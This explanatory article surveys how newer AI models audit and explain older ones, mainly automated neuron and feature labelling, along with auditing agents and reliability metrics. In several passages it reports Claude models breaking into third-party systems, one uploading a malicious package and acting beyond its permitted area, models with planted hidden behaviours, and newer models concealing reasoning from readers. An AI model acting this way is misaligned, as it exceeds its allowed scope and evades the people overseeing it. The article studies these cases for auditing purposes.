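# Can newer AI models reliably audit and explain older ones?

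## What it means for a newer model to audit an older one

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4, then its newest language model, to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, which it had released in 2019. GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to inspect by hand. GPT-4 also scored the descriptions, and the great majority scored poorly (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). OpenAI still thought the approach promising because the average score rose with the capability of the model that wrote the descriptions.

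Work of this kind has since become common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls one language model checking another's output "a default instrument of AI oversight". The *auditor* is the model that examines another, and the *target* is the model being examined. A *generation* is one of a developer's successive major releases. "Newer" means released later, and newer models are usually also more capable. GPT-4 examining GPT-2 is a clear cross-generation case. Many published experiments instead pair models of similar strength or from the same family, and good results from those may not carry over to audits across generations.

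In 2023, GPT-4 wrote *labels*, which are short natural-language descriptions of what parts of the target, such as neurons, respond to or do. The model that writes a label is the *explainer*. One way to check a neuron's label is to give it to a *simulator*, a model that predicts from the label alone how the neuron will respond to a given text.

Audits can cover more material when the auditor reviews what the target wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to look for others and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic did not specify the reviewing Claude's version in its account of the scan, so this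 is not a clear case of a newer model auditing an older one. A model that scores an answer, a transcript or a label is called a *judge*.

Reviewing transcripts only catches behaviour that already appears in them. To find other behaviour, researchers use an *investigator agent*, an auditor that plans and runs its own tests on the target with a set of tools. The benchmark *AuditBench* (2026) tests such an agent on 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers deliberately trained these *planted faults* into the models, so they know what a correct audit would find.

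Auditors also look for gaps in the training data, which are subjects or situations that the target handles badly because it saw too little of them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes something close to this. For each of ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models until they did better on the relevant benchmarks. It found a fix for all ten, but finding a fix is not quite the same as identifying what the original data lacked.

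### Neurons, activations and features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, and it outputs one number, called its *activation*, for each piece of text the model processes. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers a layer outputs. If a neuron's activation is high on words about Canada and near zero on everything else, "Canada" looks like a fair label for the neuron.

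Often, though, one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for better units. A *feature* is a direction in the activations, roughly a weighted mix of many neurons, that is supposed to stand for one concept. The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the target's activations using only a few active features at a time, and then to rebuild the original activations from those few. This restriction pushes each feature towards a narrow meaning. It is now less clear whether the extra network is worth training, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

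*Ablation* means switching off part of the network to see what changes. If the target writes about Canada just as well with the "Canada" neuron off, the neuron may respond to the subject without contributing much to the target's writing about it.

### Capability, access, lineage and time

The phrase "a newer model audits an older one" covers at least four differences between auditor and target, which don't reliably occur together.

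An auditor needs to be capable at the task in hand, and a later release date doesn't guarantee that. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several model families the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Under one prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as the human assessors 55.8% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 35.6% of the time. Under a second prompt, which used a rubric, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%, so the drop under the first prompt probably reflects how the newer model responded to an old prompt rather than a general decline in its ability to judge relevance. Even upgrades that helped overall introduced new errors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1 under the first prompt, agreement went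 up, but the newer model got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older one had got right.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) saw a similar reversal in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, where ten OpenAI and Anthropic models looked for flaws in engineering requirements. GPT-5 found a median of 47% of the flaws that human experts had identified, and GPT-5.5, released eight months later, found 30%. Neither study had one model audit another, but a reviewing auditor mostly does the same kind of work, judging text against fixed criteria.

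*Access* has nothing to do with release dates. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

- With *black-box* access an auditor can send the target inputs and study its outputs. That is enough for reviewing answers and for many kinds of probing.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, for example neuron activations.
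- With *white-box* access the auditor gets the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations and the gradients, and can train the target further. Ablation becomes possible, and so does bringing out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who wants to trace a fault to the data needs this most.

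However capable an auditor is, it can't label a model's neurons if it can reach the model only through a paid API. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is also unreliable for faults that typical tests don't trigger, such as backdoors. But more access doesn't always produce better audits. In *AuditBench*, the investigator agents did best with black-box tools. Some tools could surface the right hypothesis about the target, but the agent still failed to use them well.

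Two models share *lineage* when they have base weights or training data in common, or when the outputs of one went into training the other. In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI describes how reusing model outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before anyone found the cause, and its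 fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins.

If somebody had asked GPT-5.5 to report anything odd about the style of GPT-5.4's answers, it might well have missed the mentions of goblins. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did help to find the faulty reward, but only after people had told it which words to compare. The same worry applies to mistakes of substance. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models share more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more of them between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A newer auditor from the target's own family may therefore be more capable but less independent.

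*Time* matters because both the auditor and the audited model can change after the audit. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. By then, two of the four original models were out of service and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name. It favoured founders from elite universities in both rounds, but the effect in the second was only about four fifths as large. An audit report therefore describes one model on one date, and an unchanged model name is weak evidence that the findings still hold.

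### What "reliable" can mean

"Reliable" can mean several things, and an auditor can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

*Precision* is the share of an auditor's reported faults that are real, and *recall* is the share of real faults that it reports. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. In the requirements study by Shefa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had a median recall of 33%, a false-positive rate of 11% and a precision of 48%.

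The last two figures are consistent because sound cases outnumbered flawed ones. Shefa and colleagues had the models check each requirement against a list of quality criteria, and about 26% of those checks should have turned up a flaw. Out of 100 checks, Opus 4.7 would catch about 9 of the 26 real flaws and wrongly flag about 8 of the 74 sound cases, so roughly half its flags would be wrong. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 3 real finds and 109 false alarms. Faults can be far rarer still in transcript reviews, where Anthropic was looking for a handful of incidents among hundreds of millions of records. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this problem. Opus 4.7's median accuracy was 74%, and a judge that flagged nothing would have scored the same.

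A further test of a label or explanation is whether it predicts what the target will do on inputs that the explainer never saw. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a strict version of this test to GPT-4's labels, requiring the neuron to activate on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

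An explanation can also accurately predict when a neuron activates without identifying the neuron's causal role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "responds to full stops" could be accurate on any text and still leave open whether the neuron helps the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. Finding out requires intervening on the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for GPT-4's labels and found little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

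Explanations of behaviour can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to its models' belief that they were working in a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning. Its researchers later tested that account on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to this plan, with added evidence that the network was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on outside its permitted area stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route. The stated belief seems to have mattered much less than the first account suggested, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong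 claims based on what Claude wrote.

An audit's purpose determines which of these properties it needs. A first screening is useful even with poor precision if people have time to discard the false alarms. Anyone planning to retrain the target model needs an audit that identifies the cause of the problem.

### Why audit a model that already has a successor

The most ordinary reason to audit an older model is that people still use it. Companies build products on a particular model and don't always switch when a newer one comes out, and an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes. Regulation can also lag behind new models. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and, as Facchini points out, accepts a result as evidence for up to a year.

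An incident can also call for auditing an older model, because the model responsible is often no longer the newest by the time anyone investigates. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only after a search in August turned up transcripts that its first scan had missed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic for this kind of forensic work.

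Investigators can also use what they learn about an old model to decide where to look in the next. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. The newer models still had the fault but showed it less often. Facchini likewise found that the successors of retired models still favoured founders from elite universities, though by different amounts, and in one case the bias affected whether the model invested rather than how much.

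Finally, researchers can practise on older models, trying a method on a small or well-studied target before they rely on it for a new one. GPT-2 largely served this purpose in 2023. However, the practice may be too easy. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research lab Transluce found models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is asking. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A method that depends on reading the target's reasoning could therefore work well on an older model but miss the same behaviour in a newer one.

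A model that audits an older one usually starts out as the more capable of the two. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the reverse arrangement, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, to address a different problem. The small model Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat teaches the larger Qwen 3-4B-Base, as a stand-in for people overseeing AI that is smarter than they are. The aim is to find out how much of the stronger model's ability can be brought out with a poor teacher.

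## Labelling neurons and features

Most automatic labelling descends from a procedure that Bills and colleagues built in 2023, in which GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which wrote the labels, and the simulator, which used them to predict when each neuron would be active. A good label should let a reader who has never seen the neuron make the same prediction.

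### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, go through the procedure in detail. For each neuron, the steps are roughly these:

1. Run tens of thousands of short excerpts through the target and record the neuron's activation on every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Keep the 20 or so excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show the explainer excerpts from this set, with each token's activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to. The answer is the label.
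3. Give the simulator the label and some excerpts without their activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. Score the label by how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient, r:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction for that token, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

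Suppose that a neuron responds to Canadian cities, and that two explainers have proposed different labels for it. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | She | flew | from | Toronto | to | Ottawa | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "Canadian cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "proper nouns" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

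The real activations and the predictions from "Canadian cities" both average 2. The numerator is 80. The two sums in the denominator are 70 and 96, and the square root of their product is about 82, so the label scores 0.98. For "proper nouns", the predictions average 3, the numerator is 64 and the denominator is about 91.7, which gives 0.70. The scores differ only because of one wrong prediction, on "Friday".

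If the sentence had stopped at "Ottawa", the two labels would have scored the same. The score therefore depends a good deal on the choice of text. Excerpts that strongly activate the neuron may contain little that would expose an overly broad label, while random text may hardly activate the neuron, which leaves little to predict. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of both kinds of text. Correlation also ignores scale, so neither score would have changed if the simulator had predicted 4 wherever it predicted 8.

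A more direct test puts the predictions back into the target. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the target's output shifts. They then compare this with the shift when they hold the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

Both shifts are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations reproduced the neuron's effect perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than a constant. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case the explainer's labels carried information that the simulator could use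 but people couldn't read.

### The 2023 results

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score of GPT-4's labels as 0.151. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8. By GPT-4's own scoring, a label at that level accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. Most of these neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

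Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model in the procedure. Larger explainers wrote better labels, but the improvement was slow. Larger simulators predicted better, though still not as well as people. Scores fell sharply as the target model got larger. For cross-generation audits, these results are encouraging if the older model is also much smaller, as GPT-2 was, and less so if it is last year's largest.

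Some neurons probably scored low mainly because they respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can capture, rather than because of GPT-4's limits. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for directions in the activations that would be easier to describe. They began with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated. In the layer they used for comparison, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer and the target stayed the same, so changing only the unit being labelled raised the score almost fivefold. The comparison somewhat overstates the directions' advantage, because the search selected them for high scores.

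### Training the explainer and the simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce kept the structure of the 2023 procedure but trained models for both jobs. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model that Meta released in July 2024. Their first explainer was a version of GPT-4o mini from the same month, so the two models were from the same generation.

Each neuron in Llama needs two labels. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can fall only slightly below zero, but in Llama and many other recent models, it is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. These two signs are the neuron's *poles*, and they can respond to different things. One Llama neuron is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

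Choi and colleagues also simplified the explainer's input. They replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with running text that marked the strongly activating tokens, which raised the scores. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the labels less varied.

Variety matters because the most effective change was to have the explainer write many labels for each pole and keep the highest-scoring one. For one pole, the excerpts included English legal text in capitals, a Russian passage and an Italian one about black holes. A label about mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, "Specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A single attempt could easily have produced one of the poor labels.

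Scoring this many labels with a large simulator would have cost too much. Scoring also requires the probabilities the simulator assigns to each possible activation value, which most commercial models don't provide. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations from labels. They also trained GPT-4o mini on its own best labels, so that it needed fewer attempts to produce a good one. Labelling the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or less than five cents a neuron.

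On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and labels by a human expert scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen for outscoring three colleagues, and could revise a label after seeing its score. But the expert tried about three labels per neuron and the explainer tried 25, so the result doesn't show that a typical label from the explainer beats a typical human one.

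Much of the score also came from the simulator. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same labels with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they had not trained for the task, the automatic labels fell to 0.38 and the human ones to 0.34. The automatic labels still scored higher on 65 of 100 neurons, down from 75. Changing only the simulator lowered scores by more than a third, so comparing scores between studies is risky. The rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 is partly due to a different simulator, and the target and the text changed too. Choi and colleagues add that a trained simulator might learn to reward patterns in the labels that mean nothing to a human reader.

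Their labels also mainly describe what happens when a neuron is most active. When the researchers used the labels, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Some of the behaviour they wanted to explain also depended on weaker activations, which the labels might not cover.

### Agents that test rival labels

An explainer limited to a fixed set of excerpts can't distinguish between explanations that fit all of them equally well. If every excerpt is a French post about fixing computers, the neuron might respond to the language or to the topic. An agent can test this by writing English posts on the same topic and running them through the target model to see whether the neuron activates.

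An early agent of this kind, MAIA, labels neurons in image models. Atkinson and Feucht describe how GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, chooses tools to find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images or edit existing ones. It then uses the resulting activations to plan another experiment. On artificial neurons with known correct labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those from an earlier one-shot method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

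*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It mainly targets sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2024. Users who don't yet know which features matter can start with a topic, such as Spanish text, and a second agent looks for features that distinguish it from other text.

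To label a feature, the agent starts with one or more candidate labels. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 closely matched prompts that shouldn't. It runs them through the target and scores the label on seven measures. Three of these adapt tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which offers ways to score labels that take less compute than simulating every token. Another is the gap in activation between the two sets of prompts. The agent then looks at where the leading label did worst, writes revised labels and tests again.

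The agent corrected a label this way in the study's French case. A one-shot label had described the feature as "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, all the leading labels mentioned informal French. For another feature, the tests couldn't separate "coding snippets and equations" from technical and medical writing, so the agent reported rival labels and flagged the feature as responding to more than one thing. This is useful to an auditor, who would otherwise get one confidently stated label for a feature that may not have a single meaning.

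In the main experiment, one model wrote a one-shot label for each feature and then revised it up to four times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often one of the revised labels came out on top:

| Explainer | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 83% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, so they are from a newer generation than their targets, though different developers made the targets. GPT-4o mini is about as old as its target.

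These percentages are less impressive than they look because each original label competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random choice would pick a revised label 80% of the time. The average number may have been lower, since the agent could stop early, but a 64% win rate is still not strong evidence that GPT-4o mini's revisions helped. The agent also wrote the test prompts and used the same measures to guide its revisions and to rank the results. The French example shows that testing can fix a bad label. A clearer measure of how often it does so would use tests written by a separate model and compare each original label with a single final revision.

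### The claim that most neurons are readable

Researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features because they believed most neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this belief in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata is well placed to compare neurons with features, since Bills and colleagues credit Cammarata with the original idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons.

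According to Cammarata, the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of the neuron poles had a single main job, though many also had minor related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

As an example of an offshoot, Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history shows that each use grew out of the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing in neurons arises this way.

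*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had earlier co-written *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which examined the weaknesses of neuron labels. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

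Potts was responding to an essay presented as "a working hypothesis", and Goodfire published measurements the following month. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with better labels, because a model's behaviour comes from many neurons acting together, and knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show how they combine. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and has said that some readers took the claims too far.

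### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Research agents experimented on the neurons and wrote the labels. The abstract doesn't name the model behind these agents, so its figures alone can't count as evidence about a newer model labelling an older one.

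Tigges and colleagues gave each label to a judge model and tested whether it could use the label in three ways:

- It told passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the simulated activations in its place, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.
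- It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Distinguishing a neuron's activating passages from random text is a fairly easy test of its label. One of the paper's neurons responds to Colorado and, much more rarely, to tornadoes. A judge given the label "Colorado" would do well at separating passages about Denver from random web pages, and would seldom see a tornado passage that could show the label is incomplete. Matched controls like those Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes would be a stricter test.

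The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures whether the label captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The test resembles the ablation score that Bills and colleagues proposed but found too computationally demanding to use widely. However, the 73% is a share of the damage that can be undone, not of all the damage. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be undone, recovering 73% of the 8 would undo 5.8 units and leave 4.2. The test also covers only strong activations.

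Writing text to excite a neuron tests whether the label is specific enough to act on. Atkinson and Feucht describe an older method, SASC, that works in much the same way. A helper model writes text to fit the label, and the score is how much more the neuron responds to that text than to unrelated text. On artificial test cases with known answers, SASC found the right description 88% of the time. But a label can pass this test and still be incomplete. For example, text about Colorado could excite the Colorado neuron more than any earlier text without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

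Tigges and colleagues justify their focus on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's *loss*, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. This is an average over text, so weak activations could still matter a great deal on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

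inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked this result on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

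Goodfire's 7.8% figure doesn't count the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The study found that with this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, keeps 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it hasn't yet checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

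Labels are less useful in an audit when a model uses many neurons to produce each word, even if every label is accurate. To explain one word from the largest Gemma 3 model, an auditor might have to consider 286,000 labelled neurons, and would need some way to summarise them.

Another objection concerns the text used to test labels. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to look inside models mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so labels should be tested on surprising inputs. It suggests nonsense text, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A label that holds on ordinary text could fail on any of these.

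### From 1.7% to 90%

Too many other things changed between Cammarata's two figures for the difference to measure how much better AI has become at explaining AI.

The target changed from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in the version studied, to a modern model about twenty times as large. Bills and colleagues found that labels get worse as targets get larger, so the increase in size alone would be expected to lower label quality. Changes in architecture may have raised it. Bills and colleagues got higher scores by training targets with different activation functions. Cammarata reports a much larger effect in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were originally easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

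The unit being counted also changed, from the whole neuron to the pole. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two jobs, one per pole. Counting poles is reasonable for models whose neurons can have a different job at each pole, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would.

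Much of the difference probably comes from how success is defined. In 2023 a neuron scored well if a simulator could predict its activations from a short label. A low score could mean that the neuron responded to a jumble of unrelated things, that GPT-4 had missed the pattern, or that the simulator had misread a good label. Cammarata asks whether a neuron has one main job, and allows related offshoots. The "do it yourself" neuron could easily pass this test but score poorly under the 2023 procedure if its label mentioned only the letters "iy".

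Researchers can also infer what a neuron does from its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Its automatic label, of the kind that Choi and colleagues produce, doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap examined outputs in this way, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This supports Cammarata's general picture, although the figure is a share of cases, not of neurons. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

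The 90% figure also depends on the threshold for counting an activation. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on which activations count and how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with these choices, and puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% in small samples that considered only strong activations. The essay treats the 90% as a rough indication, which seems right. It shouldn't be presented in an audit report as the probability that a label is correct.

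Better explainers and tools may well account for some of the rise, but GPT-4's limits were only part of the problem in 2023. Cammarata notes that when Anthropic had a rater examine neurons in a small one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Changing only the explainer

To measure what a newer explainer adds, one would change only the model that writes the labels and keep the target, the text and the simulator the same. Bills and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2023 and found slow gains, which are the most direct evidence here on whether more capable models write better labels.

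Choi and colleagues also compared explainers on the same target with the same simulator. With 50 attempts, their trained version of GPT-4o mini matched a score that would have taken the original about 150. They then used labels from the trained version to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model and a copy of the target, which did slightly better than the trained GPT-4o mini. In this experiment, training for the task and making more attempts improved scores without a stronger model. The gains may be partly specific to the simulator, however, because it was used to choose the labels on which the explainers trained.

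Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used three explainers on the same family of targets, but they compared each explainer with its own one-shot labels, on different numbers of features. Their results therefore don't show which explainer wrote the best labels. Claude Sonnet 4's 83% win rate, for example, doesn't mean that its labels were better than GPT-4o mini's, because an explainer with poor first attempts could have a high win rate simply by having more to correct.

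Some people expect the explainer's strength to matter less and less. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones, based on the hypothesis that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Choi and colleagues' small explainer is consistent with that, though it labelled a model of its own size.

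None of these experiments tests a 2026 model on the neurons that GPT-4 labelled poorly in 2023. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because OpenAI released its code, along with its labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. A researcher could have a current model write new labels from the same excerpts, keep the original simulator if it is still available, and score both sets of labels again on fresh text. If the new labels scored only a little higher, that would suggest the main obstacle is the neurons themselves or the demand for a short label. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the newer target that will test Cammarata's 90% figure.

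## Checking whether a label is true

A label can get a perfect simulation score even when half of what it predicts is false. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but that the explainer labels "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, and otherwise the wrong label would score as well as the right one.

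An auditor who plans to act on a label therefore has to look for the texts that could prove it wrong.

### All and only what the label describes

If the label "days of the week" is literally true, the neuron activates on every mention of a day and on nothing else. In 2023, the Stanford researchers behind the "2001" example tested both conditions for GPT-4's labels of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They randomly selected 300 neurons from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

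To test "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence using each. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label. They also checked these texts by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed any invalid or ambiguous ones.

On average, 64% of the texts that fit a label activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fit its label (recall). The labels did better than random pairings of labels and neurons, which gave a combined score of zero. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

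The test may have been a little harsh because it counted any activation above zero. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a modern model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions fit strong activations better. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall. An auditor could avoid picking one cut-off by reporting results for weak and strong activations separately.

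The individual errors are more useful to an auditor than the averages. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, changing "negligible impact" to "drastic impact", the neuron responded about as strongly, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that followed other words.

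Some labels are too vague to test as written. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", which could cover almost anything. The auditor has to decide what such a label means before seeing the results, because otherwise they could make nearly any result fit.

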